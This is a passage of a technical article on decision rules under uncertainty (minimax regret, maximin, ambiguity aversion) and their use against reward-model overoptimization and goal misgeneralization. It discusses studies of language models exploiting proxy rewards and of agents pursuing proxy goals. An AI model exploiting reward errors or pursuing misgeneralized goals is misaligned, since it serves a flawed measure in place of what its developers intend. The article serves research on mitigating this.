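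In another of their examples, a policymaker has two studies from other populations, each with a standard error of 1. The first study estimates an effect of 5, and the policy's effect in that population may differ from its effect in the target population by up to 2. The second estimates an effect of −0.05, and the difference may be up to 1. Subtracting 2 from the first estimate for the difference in populations and 1.96 for noise still leaves a benefit of about 1, but the minimax regret rule uses only the second study and rejects the policy.

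Lim and Park's remedy is to choose in advance a rule for using the data to narrow the list of states, then minimize the largest regret over the states that remain. In the treatment example, any reasonable rule would leave only states in which B is better. This approach seems better for a developer who has already tested a proxy, because the worst case is at least consistent with the test results.

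### How unused options change the choice

Suppose a company bans pressures above 5. A developer who planned to use 4.47 might expect this to make no difference. But the best gain available under mild error has fallen from 5 to 3.75, so the regret under mild error is now smaller at every remaining pressure. The two regrets are equal when

3.75 − (d − 0.05·d²) = 0.25·(d − 2)²,

which gives d = √13.75 = 3.71. The choice falls by 0.76 although nobody would have chosen a banned option.

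| Highest pressure allowed | Best gain if mild | Minimax regret choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or more | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 4.36 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.32 |

None of these bans would affect the maximin choice of 2 or the choice of 3.33 by a Bayesian with even odds.

The last row also complicates the no-loss requirement. The choice is 3.32 if the developer measures regret only against pressures within the cap of 4, but it is 4 if the developer still measures regret against a pressure of 10, which the requirement rules out. Either is defensible, but the developer has to decide whether a forbidden option counts as a missed opportunity, as does anyone who designs a training algorithm to limit regret.

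Adding options can change the choice too. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is the only best one in some state, adding a suitable new option can make the original option the minimax regret choice. For example, suppose another training method would gain 5 under severe error but lose 20 under mild error. A developer who has to pick a single option using this rule would not pick the new method, because its regret under mild error is 25. But the new method raises the best gain under severe error from 1 to 5, which lowers the chosen pressure from 4.47 to 2.

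Only an option that is strictly the best in some state can have this effect. Banning pressures above 10 changes nothing, since 10 is better than all of them under both kinds of error. People's choices, however, can be affected by options that are never the best. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) describes an experiment in which 36 percent of people preferred a good pen to $6 in cash. Among other people who were also offered an unattractive pen, 46 percent chose the good one. Adding the unattractive pen wouldn't change a choice made by minimax regret, because that pen is never the best option.

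### Which conditions each rule keeps

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares such rules by which reasonable-sounding conditions each satisfies. The table shows the conditions that matter most here and includes, for comparison, a Bayesian who gives every state equal probability.

| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding an option never changes the ranking of the others | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps |
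| Adding an option that is never the only best one changes nothing | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| A bonus that depends only on the state changes nothing | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Listing the same state twice changes nothing | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |

The first condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The third, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls bonus invariance, explains much of the difference between maximin and minimax regret. Suppose the supplier of a reward model promises to pay the developer 4 if the error is severe, whatever pressure the developer uses. The payment doesn't change the effect of any choice. But the best payoff is now 5 in both states, and the maximin pressure rises from 2 to 4.47.

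Minimax regret chooses the option that maximin would choose if, within each state, every option received the same bonus, set so that the best payoff was equal in all states. Actual bonuses of this kind therefore don't change its choice. Options that aren't chosen can still affect the choice, because the size of each imaginary bonus depends on the best option in that state.

A Bayesian who gives every state equal probability avoids both problems, but their choice of pressure depends on how the developer describes the states. With one mild and one severe state, the best pressure is 3.33. If the developer lists severe error twice, once for each of two possible causes, its probability rises to two thirds and the best pressure falls to 2.73. A Bayesian with a considered prior can instead divide the original probability between the two causes. This violates another of Milnor's conditions, that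 the rule should treat all states alike, but a developer with real information about the probabilities shouldn't follow that condition.

*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) uses full independence, a broader condition than bonus invariance. Under this condition, the developer should choose the same option even if there is a fixed probability that the choice will have no effect and the payoff will depend only on the state. Maximin satisfies the condition only when that payoff is the same in every state.

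Puppe and Schlag proved that, given several basic conditions, maximin is the only rule that satisfies both independence of irrelevant alternatives and this weaker form of independence. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies full independence and is unaffected by adding options that are never the single best choice. Their proof requires the possible payoffs in different states to overlap. For instance, if every outcome in a recession is worse than every outcome in a boom, a rule based only on payoffs in the boom can satisfy the same conditions as maximin.

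### Does the dependence on unused options matter?

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because an undesirable option can affect the choice among the others. Savage agreed that this would be absurd in a rule for finding the best option, like telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken. He defended the rule by saying that nobody claimed it finds the best option. He argued that a sensible, consistent ranking of all options practically requires personal probabilities, and that people turn to minimax regret when their probabilities are too vague for that.

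Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of this condition as the sign that a decision maker perceives ambiguity. With a single prior, the average of the best payoffs doesn't depend on what the developer chooses, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average gain, and unused options have no effect on the choice. With several priors, unused options can change the choice, and *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no single ranking of options can describe such choices.

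Savage also thought the violation looked more natural when a group must compromise. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might settle on duck after learning that goose is available. Similarly, suppose one member of a development team believes the error is mild and another believes it is severe. Each member's objection to a proposed pressure is the gain they think it gives up, and minimax regret minimizes the larger objection. If the company bans pressures above 5, the optimist objects less to the remaining pressures, so the compromise moves toward the pessimist's choice.

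Manski argues that a violation matters only if it makes the results worse. He points out that when the minimax regret choice is unique, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. That is true of both 4.47 and 3.71 in the example. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that such conditions can't settle the matter unless we also consider the context of the decision. Others, such as the economist Ken Binmore, agree with Chernoff.

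Manski's argument shows that a violation need not lead to a bad choice. But it gives no rule for which options to include, and someone with an interest in the outcome could add or remove options to influence the result. The developer should probably measure regret only against available options, and check how much the choice changes when doubtful ones are left out.

### Splitting cases between two models

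Sometimes a developer doesn't have to use one option for everything. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who can give treatment A to some people and treatment B to others. The average result is between L_A and U_A for A, and between L_B and U_B for B. If either treatment could be the better one, minimax regret gives B to the fraction

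(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

The numerator is the most the planner could lose by giving everyone A, and the other term in the denominator is the most they could lose by giving everyone B.

Suppose an optimized model's gain over the reference policy is somewhere between −2 and 3. To minimize the largest regret, the developer sends 3/(3 + 2), or 60 percent, of cases to the optimized model and the rest to the reference policy. If the gain is 3, the developer misses it on 40 percent of cases, for a regret of 1.2. If the gain is −2, the developer takes that loss on 60 percent of cases, also for a regret of 1.2. The largest regret would be 2 if the developer used only the optimized model and 3 if it used only the reference policy.

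Maximin sends no cases to the optimized model, because any use of it could bring the average result below zero. A Bayesian has no reason to split the cases either, since an average of two expected gains can't be higher than the larger one. For example, if the optimized model's gain is equally likely to be −2 or 3, its expected gain is 0.5, so a Bayesian sends it every case.

Splitting cases between the models helps under minimax regret because the payoffs are linear. Each additional case sent to the optimized model lowers the regret by a fixed amount if the model is good and raises it by a fixed amount if the model is bad, so the developer can balance the two possible mistakes. Flipping one coin to choose a model for everybody would balance them only on average, because every case would still go to the same model.

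Splitting cases between different pressures doesn't help in the curved example. If the pressures have mean m and variance v across cases, the average gain is

m − c·m² − c·v.

Using a pressure of m for every case avoids the last term, so it is better whatever c is. For instance, sending half the cases to a model at pressure 2 and half to a model at pressure 10 gains 3.4 under mild error and loses 7 under severe error. A single model at pressure 6 gains 4.2 under mild error and loses 3 under severe error.

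A developer who has only the models at pressures 2 and 10 can lower the largest regret from 3.2 to 2.67 by sending one sixth of the cases to the stronger model. But training one model at pressure 4.47 would lower it to 1.53.

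## Training language models to limit regret

A language model gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability, so it can split its cases much as Manski's planner does. Minimax regret can therefore favour dividing the probability between two good answers even if the reward model scores one higher. Wang, Liu and Blanchet turned this idea into a training method in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and compared it with ordinary training and a worst-case-value rule.

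(The word "regret" also has another use in this field. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* uses it in an account of how people form preferences, not as a guard against errors in the reward.)

### The ambiguity set around the learned reward

Users prefer different answers, so Wang and colleagues describe the true objective as a distribution over reward functions, one for each user. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the learned reward. This distance is roughly the smallest average change in rewards needed to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025), by Fiechtner and Blanchet, had already studied regret over such sets in general, because guarding against the worst-case value can make decisions too conservative.

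The set becomes much simpler for a language model. The model's expected reward depends only on each answer's average reward across users, so the developer can ignore the rest of the distribution. If r_i is the proxy score of answer i and s_i is its true average reward, the set contains every list of true rewards with

|s_1 − r_1| + |s_2 − r_2| + … ≤ δ,

where δ is the ambiguity budget for the prompt.

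Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with proxy scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the error budget is 0.5. B could then be worth as much as 1.3, or A as little as 0.5. The error could also be split, with A worth 0.8 and B worth 1.1. But if A is worth 0.5, the scores of B and C must be exact, because the error on A uses the whole budget.

Each prompt has its own budget. If the model could also choose its answers to each prompt independently, the developer could solve the problem one prompt at a time and combine the solutions. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can only approximate the combined solution. Splitting the problem by prompt is still useful because minimax regret problems are often too hard to solve, while the single-prompt problem has an exact formula for its solution.

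### The adversary's best move

Let p_i be the probability that the model gives answer i. The model's regret is the reward of the best answer minus the model's average reward. Regret is largest when an adversary who knows the model's probabilities picks the true rewards.

If the adversary raises the reward of answer k by δ, the model's average reward rises too, but only by δ·p_k. The gap between them therefore grows by δ·(1 − p_k). Lowering the reward of some other answer j by δ would widen the gap by δ·p_j, which is never more, because the probabilities sum to one. The adversary can therefore do no better than to spend the whole budget on raising one answer. The largest regret is

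δ + (largest value of r_k − δ·p_k) − average proxy score.

The adversary targets the answer with the largest r_k − δ·p_k, which is an answer that scores well but that the model rarely gives. If the model always gives A, the adversary raises B to 1.3 and causes a regret of 0.3. The model can reduce this regret by sometimes giving B, but that lowers its average proxy score.

### The water-filling solution

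Wang and colleagues found the probabilities that make the largest regret as small as possible. Choose a level t, and give each answer that scores above t a probability of

(r_i − t)/δ.

We then lower t until the probabilities sum to one, which happens at t = 0.65 in the example. A gets 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, B gets 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, and C gets nothing. The adversary can cause a regret of 0.21 by raising either A or B, and raising C causes less. The solution balances two possible mistakes, as a pressure of 4.47 does in the running example.

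There is an exception when the top answer has many close competitors. Suppose ten answers, rather than one, score 0.8. Giving each of them a probability of 0.01 would lower the average score by 0.02, but it would take only 0.005 off what the adversary could gain by raising the score of one of them. Hedging would therefore increase the largest regret, so the model should always give A. In general, the level stops falling when covering more answers would lower the average score by more than it would reduce the adversary's gain, and any leftover probability goes to the top answer.

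### Why the regret rule uses the proxy's ranking

Under the worst-case-value rule, the adversary instead lowers the model's average reward as far as possible, by taking the whole budget off its most likely answer. This gives a worst-case value of

average proxy score − δ × (largest probability).

The best response is to split the probability equally among some number of top-scoring answers. In the example, A and B get 0.5 each.

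| Probabilities of A, B and C | Average proxy score | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 (always A) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 (regret rule) | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 (worst-case-value rule) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The worst-case-value policy has a higher maximum regret than a policy that trusts the proxy. It reaches that maximum if A is really worth 1.5, because the model then gives the much better answer only half the time.

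The worst-case-value rule uses the proxy's ranking to decide which answers to include, then gives those answers equal probability. Its penalty depends on the size of the largest probability, not on which answer has it. If B's score fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the rule would still split the probability equally. The regret rule would cut B's probability from 0.3 to 0.1, because the adversary would have to use more of the budget just to bring B level with A. With A and ten answers at 0.8, the worst-case-value rule gives all eleven equal probability, while the regret rule always chooses A.

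The next table shows how the two policies change with the budget in the original example.

| Budget δ | Regret rule | Worst-case-value rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.31 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

With a large budget, both rules approach equal probabilities for all answers. This is a strange kind of caution for a language model, since almost all possible texts are gibberish. It happens because the ambiguity set allows errors on gibberish to be as large as errors on ordinary answers and does not depend on the reference policy. Penalties based on KL or chi-squared divergence instead pull the model back to the reference policy as the developer's uncertainty grows.

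### When the ranking is correct

Wang and colleagues proved that if the true rewards rank the answers in the same order as the proxy, the regret rule's policy has at least as high a true value as the worst-case-value rule's policy, given the same budget. If the two policies also differ and no two answers have the same true reward, the regret rule's policy has a higher true value.

The proof compares how much probability each rule gives to the top answer, to the top two together, and so on. The regret rule gives at least as much in every case. Switching from the worst-case-value rule to the regret rule therefore only moves probability up the ranking, which can't lower the true value if the ranking is right. For example, if A, B and C are really worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the true value is 0.85 for the regret policy and 0.75 for the worst-case-value policy.

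However, a developer who knew the ranking was right would not hedge, and would get a value of 1 by always giving A. So the theorem shows that the regret rule loses less than the worst-case-value rule when hedging turns out to be unnecessary. When the ranking is wrong, the worst-case-value rule can do better. If A is really worth 0.8 and B is worth 1.1, which the budget allows, the worst-case-value policy gets 0.95, the regret policy gets 0.89, and always giving A gets 0.8.

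Wang and colleagues give a second reason to prefer regret, which doesn't require a correct ranking. Suppose two policies both give a certain answer with probability 0.6. An error of 0.5 in that answer's score changes each policy's value by 0.3 but doesn't change the difference between the two values. Regret depends only on such differences, so errors that affect all the plausible policies equally cancel out, whereas they count in full toward worst-case value. This can give the regret rule a tighter guarantee on true value, but it doesn't always.

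### Turning the formula into a reward bonus

A developer can't list every possible answer to a prompt, so training has to work from samples. The method builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them with the reward model. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

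To limit regret, the developer only has to change the scores. Wang and colleagues showed that training moves in the same direction as ordinary training would if δ were added to the score of the adversary's target. If the model always gives A, for example, the target is B, so B's score rises from 0.8 to 1.3 and training makes B more likely. Once B's probability passes 0.3, the target becomes A, and training makes B less likely.

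Many methods against overoptimization lower the reward for suspicious answers, but this one raises the reward for good-looking answers that the model rarely gives. This discourages the model from converging on a single answer.

The adversary's true target will usually be missing from a small group of samples. The final version of the method therefore shares the bonus among answers in proportion to

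exp((r_i − δ·p_i)/τ),

where a higher temperature τ makes the shares more equal. This changes the objective by at most τ·log n, where n is the number of possible answers. For text, that limit is too loose to be reassuring. If answers can have up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, log n is nearly 1,500. Whether the approximation is good enough is therefore a question for experiments.

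Two further changes make the method practical. Any complete answer has a tiny probability, so the method divides that probability by the total for the sampled group. The method also increases the budget as the model's KL divergence from its starting point grows, because the reward model is probably less accurate on unfamiliar answers. The extra computation is small, since the model already computes the necessary probabilities when it generates the answers.

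### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, and the gold reward model was a different, larger one. The proxy and gold models scored the same answer higher in 85.7 percent of pairs. Each run had 300 updates, with 16 prompts per update and 16 answers per prompt.

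They compared their method with several others, including PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. The penalized ensemble averages five reward models and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. The table shows each method at the point where its gold reward was highest, averaged over five random seeds. Rewards are gains over the initial model.

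| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret rule, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Regret rule, whole bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Penalized ensemble | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case-value rule | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The full regret method gained about 13 percent more gold reward than GRPO, with a lower proxy reward and a smaller KL. A developer would hope to see these results from a method that exploits the proxy less.

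The worst-case-value rule did worse than no protection at all. It reached almost the same KL and proxy reward as the full regret method, but little more than half the gold reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the rule's poor performance to excessive pessimism, but that doesn't fit these results very well, because an overly cautious method should have changed the model too little. The rule seems to have moved the model just as far in a worse direction, perhaps because it gives too little weight to differences between high-scoring answers.

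The variant that gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer follows the exact formula most closely, but it scored 1.17, lower than GRPO. It still did much better than the worst-case-value rule, so the results support limiting regret over maximizing worst-case value. The advantage over ordinary training, however, depends on how the developer shares the bonus and sets the budget, as well as on the decision rule.

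The tuning also makes the method's lead over GRPO less certain. The researchers chose the full version's settings from 20 combinations, using a gold reward model that a real developer wouldn't have, and they describe no similar search for the other methods. The same gold model had labelled 20,000 pairs of answers to train the proxy. The comparison also uses each method's peak, which a developer could find only by measuring the gold reward during training. All of the methods could deteriorate if training moved the model too far.

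None of the runs used a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether limiting regret works better than the most common protection. The model was also very small by current standards. The experiment used a second reward model in place of human judgment, which has the same drawback as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The benefit also depended on the proxy's quality. When Wang and colleagues used a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 percent of pairs, the methods performed much more alike. Before its extra training, the original small proxy agreed on only 73.6 percent of pairs, and overoptimization was more severe. They conclude that the method helps most when the proxy is informative but clearly imperfect.

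### Choosing training situations with high regret

An adversary can also choose the situations in which an agent trains. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used this approach against goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Unlike overoptimization, this can happen even when the reward is correct. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, and it will then ignore cheese anywhere else.

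Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes, so it only weakly penalizes this mistake. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops at any policy within 0.001 of the best average, it could stop at this one. The mouse would then fail badly if it were released into mazes where the cheese is usually elsewhere.

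Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that minimax regret avoids this. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best for any mix of mazes. Otherwise, the adversary could pick the mazes where the policy does badly. The guarantee is strong because the mouse sees the maze before it moves, so one policy can act optimally in every maze and have no regret. The developer in the running example has to choose a pressure before learning c, so they can't reduce the largest regret below 1.53.

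If the agent can't see everything that matters, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee weakens. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* points out that once the agent's regret is no higher than this unavoidable amount in every situation, the adversary picks only situations where regret can't fall further. The agent then stops improving in the others, even where it could still do better. The paper proposes a refined rule to address this.

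### Results in three simulated mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three environments. In each, they varied the share of training mazes where the true and proxy goals conflict, testing zero and shares from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Mazes where the goals conflict | Share that ordinary training needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | The cheese is somewhere else | About 10% |
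| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | The cheese and the dish are apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys, even unneeded ones | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

In the third environment, the mouse gets a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting as many keys as possible is close to the best strategy when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when they are plentiful.

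The regret-based methods keep a collection of mazes in which the agent's estimated regret is high, and train the agent on those. The simpler method draws new mazes from the ordinary training mix and keeps the ones with high regret. ACCEL, a more advanced method, also makes small edits to mazes in its collection. Both usually made mazes with conflicting goals much more common than in the ordinary mix. In the corner environment, every regret-based method trained the agent to pursue the correct goal when only 1 percent of the original mazes had conflicting goals, and some succeeded with fewer.

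In the dish environment, when conflicting mazes were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training were less effective than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

ACCEL's performance depended heavily on how regret was estimated. When the researchers calculated the exact regret by solving each maze, ACCEL worked well in all three environments, even if only one maze in 100,000 had conflicting goals. A developer usually can't calculate the best possible reward, so they also tried an estimate that doesn't require it: the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in a maze minus its current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. The agent seldom got a high reward by chance when there were few chests, so the estimate was too low in the mazes that mattered.

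The adversary also has to be able to find conflicting mazes. All the methods except ACCEL with exact regret had trouble when these were too rare. When the original mix contained none, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Otherwise, even the version with exact regret failed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that picks mazes where the agent's reward is low. In the corner environment, walls completely blocked the way to the cheese in about 80 percent of the mazes it collected for most training mixes, compared with 18 percent of ordinary mazes. The agents learned so little that they performed badly even with the cheese in the corner. An adversary that looks for high regret would not favor these blocked mazes, because no policy could do better in them.

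These experiments required the true reward, both to train the agent and to estimate its regret. The adversary could detect the mouse's mistake because a mouse that went to the empty corner received no reward. A developer training a chatbot, however, has only the proxy score. If the chatbot exploits an error in the reward model, its proxy score is high and its measured regret is low, so the adversary would pass over the prompts where the chatbot needs correcting.

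## Rules between one prior and the worst case

A developer may have a rough idea of how often reward models have severe errors without trusting any exact figure. The Bayesian rule needs an exact figure, while maximin and minimax regret don't use what the developer knows about the odds. Several rules in between use probabilities but give extra weight to bad outcomes in case the probabilities are wrong. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

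Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might want such a rule. Many people would rather bet on red, which they know has a one in three chance, than on black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which they know has a two in three chance, than on "red or yellow". No single prior justifies both choices, because the first requires black's chance to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third. Formenti considers such choices reasonable, at least when the stakes are high.

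### The worst case over a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The decision maker lists a set of priors, works out an option's average payoff under each, and judges the option by the lowest average:

value of d = lowest E[V(d)] over the priors in the set.

Statisticians use the name robust Bayes for methods that replace one prior with a set in this way. The rule is ordinary Bayesian choice if the set contains one prior and maximin if it contains every possible prior.

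Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if they followed this rule. The most important condition is that hedging between two equally good options, by choosing one at random with known probabilities, must be at least as good as taking either. For example, a bet on black could have no chance of winning, and so could a bet on yellow, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a chance of exactly one third, whatever the urn contains.

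Suppose a developer thinks the chance of severe error is between 40 and 60 percent. At every pressure, the average gain is lowest at 60 percent, so the developer chooses a pressure of 2.94, which is best for that chance. The lower end of the range has no effect, so a developer whose range was 10 to 60 percent would make the same choice.

Contamination is a simple way to build such a set. The developer starts with one prior but allows for a share ε of the probability to be somewhere else entirely:

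value of d = (1 − ε)·E[V(d)] + ε·(worst V(d)).

With even odds and ε = 0.2, severe error gets 0.8·50 + 20 = 60 percent of the weight, so the best pressure is again 2.94. The gain is 2.51 if the error is mild and 0.78 if it is severe. Compared with the Bayesian choice of 3.33, this pressure raises the gain under severe error by 0.22 and lowers the average gain at even odds by only 0.02.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule in 1951 that needs no prior. It gives a weight w to an option's worst payoff and the rest to its best:

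value of d = w·(worst V(d)) + (1 − w)·(best V(d)).

In the running example, severe error is the worst case at every positive pressure, so w works just like a probability of severe error. A w of 0.5 gives a pressure of 3.33, and a w of 0.6 gives 2.94.

Hurwicz's rule can discourage hedging, though. Suppose one option pays 10 in the first of three states, another pays 10 in the second, and neither pays anything in the third. Each has a value of 10·(1 − w). Splitting cases equally between them pays 5 in the first two states and nothing in the third, so its value is 5·(1 − w). The rule ranks the split below either option even when w, the weight on the worst case, is 0.9. This is an odd result for a cautious developer, and it occurs because the rule uses only each option's best and worst payoffs.

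### Smooth ambiguity aversion

With a set of priors, every prior is either in or out. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the decision maker give each probability model a weight instead. The value of an option is

average over models of φ(expected payoff under that model),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is the Bayesian rule. If φ flattens out as payoffs rise, a loss under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another, so the decision maker prefers options that do about equally well under all the models.

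Klibanoff and colleagues see the smooth rule's main advantage as separating beliefs from attitudes. A developer who uses maxmin with a range of 40 to 60 percent may have poor information or just be cautious, and no one can tell which from the range alone. In the smooth rule, the weights represent the information and φ represents the caution, so a team could agree on the weights while disagreeing about how careful to be.

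The usual choice of φ is

φ(x) = −exp(−a·x)/a,

where a larger a means more aversion to ambiguity. In the running example, each value of c is a model, and its expected payoff is d − c·d². With even odds, the best pressure satisfies

1 − 0.1·d = (0.5·d − 1)·exp(0.2·a·d²).

For a = 1, this gives d = 2.45, with a gain of 2.15 under mild error and 0.95 under severe error. For a = 0.1, d is 3.13, close to the Bayesian choice, and for a = 5, d is 2.03, close to maximin.

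The coefficient a depends on the units of the payoff, so a value of 1 has no meaning without them. One way to choose a is to decide what certain gain would be acceptable in place of an ambiguous option. Suppose an option gains 0 under one model and 2 under another, and the two models are equally weighted. A developer with a = 1 would accept a certain gain of 0.57 instead, although the option's average gain is 1.

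Klibanoff and colleagues derived their rule partly from people's preferences among bets on which model is right, which is awkward if nobody can ever settle such a bet. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) derived the same rule from preferences among ordinary options. They studied the case where the decision maker believes that enough data would reveal the right model. That case seems to fit the running example, since enough human judgments would reveal c.

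### Multiplier preferences

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a similar rule from control theory, where engineers design controllers that still work when their model of a machine is slightly wrong. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe the problem as a game against an adversary who can change the probabilities but whose changes are limited by KL divergence. In the version called multiplier preferences, the adversary pays for each change:

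value of d = lowest value of (E_P[V(d)] + λ·KL(P from P₀)).

P₀ is the developer's prior and P is the adversary's alternative. This KL divergence compares two sets of beliefs about the error, unlike the KL penalty in training, which compares two policies. A large λ penalizes departures from P₀ heavily, so the developer mostly trusts the prior.

The adversary's best response multiplies the probability of each state by exp(−V/λ) and rescales, which moves probability toward bad outcomes. Substituting this back gives

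value of d = −λ·log E[exp(−V(d)/λ)].

This formula ranks pressures in the same order as the smooth rule with a = 1/λ, so setting λ to 1 also gives a pressure of 2.45. At that pressure, the adversary raises the chance of severe error from 50 to 77 percent, and a Bayesian who believed the chance was 77 percent would choose 2.45.

The next table shows how the rules respond to different beliefs. In the last column, the developer keeps even odds between mild and severe error but adds a 1 percent chance that c is 10.

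| Rule | Even odds | 1% chance of severe error | Even odds plus 1% chance of c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian | 3.33 | 9.62 | 2.01 |
| 20% contamination | 2.94 | 5.46 | 0.23 |
| Smooth with a = 1, or multiplier with λ = 1 | 2.45 | 4.38 | 0.48 |
| Maximin | 2 | 2 | 0.05 |

Unlike maximin, the two intermediate rules allow much more pressure when severe error is unlikely. But an unlikely disaster still greatly reduces the pressure they allow. Contamination moves 20 percent of the probability to c = 10, however implausible that value is. The smooth rule starts from the developer's 1 percent, but its exponential gives the potential loss far more weight. A developer using either rule therefore has to decide carefully which disasters belong on the list.

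### Doubting every model on the list

The rules so far guard against wrong probabilities for mild and severe error. The developer might also doubt the formula d − c·d². Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, distinguish doubt about the prior from doubt about the models the prior covers. They show that the multiplier formula can represent either kind of doubt, depending on which probabilities the adversary may change. In their framework, the standard axioms for multiplier preferences describe doubt about the prior, even though worry about wrong models inspired the formula.

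Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues treat the two doubts separately. They call the models on the decision maker's list structured, because there is some scientific or practical reason for each. All other probability distributions are unstructured, and they serve only to test how badly things could go if every listed model were wrong. An unstructured model counts for less the further it is from the nearest structured one. If KL divergence measures that distance, the rule has two steps:

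1. For each listed model, compute −λ·log E[exp(−payoff/λ)], where the average is over the outcomes that the model predicts.
2. Judge the option by the lowest of these values.

A lower parameter λ represents more concern about misspecification. Taking the lowest value across models represents aversion to ambiguity. The 2025 version of the paper also allows other ways to combine the values, including a Bayesian average.

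Applying this to the running example requires models that predict a range of outcomes. Suppose that for a given c, the gain is normal with mean d − c·d² and standard deviation 0.5·d, so stronger pressure has less predictable results. For a normal distribution, the first step subtracts the variance divided by 2λ from the mean. With λ = 1, it subtracts 0.125·d², which is the same as adding 0.125 to every c on the list.

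| How the developer combines the models | No concern about misspecification | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average with even odds | 3.33 | 1.82 |
| Lowest value | 2 | 1.33 |

Both pressures in the last column are below 2. For both values of c on the list, a pressure of 2 does better on average than either one, so they make sense only if the list may be wrong. If c were really 0.6, a pressure of 1.33 would gain 0.27, while a pressure of 2 would lose 0.4.

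Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use this kind of disagreement to define concern about misspecification. A decision maker is neutral toward misspecification if they always prefer the option that all the listed models favour. They prove that only maxmin over the listed models is neutral within the family of rules that take the lowest value. A decision maker who uses maxmin is therefore cautious about which listed model is right, but assumes that one of them is.

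The KL version can protect against outcomes that are unlikely under a listed model, but not against outcomes that have zero probability under it. The penalty is infinite for any alternative that gives such an outcome positive probability. If the models predicted an exact gain for each c, the first step would change nothing and the developer would go back to a pressure of 2.

### One formula for reward-model ensembles

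Developers already use simple versions of these rules with ensembles, which are sets of reward models trained for the same task. Every model scores each answer, and the scores are combined into one number for training. Coste and colleagues (2024) compared using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how one formula connects all three. They treat an answer's reward r as uncertain, with the ensemble's scores as samples from its distribution. An adversary can change that distribution at a cost of β per nat of KL divergence. This is the multiplier problem again, so the answer's effective reward is

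−β·log E[exp(−r/β)].

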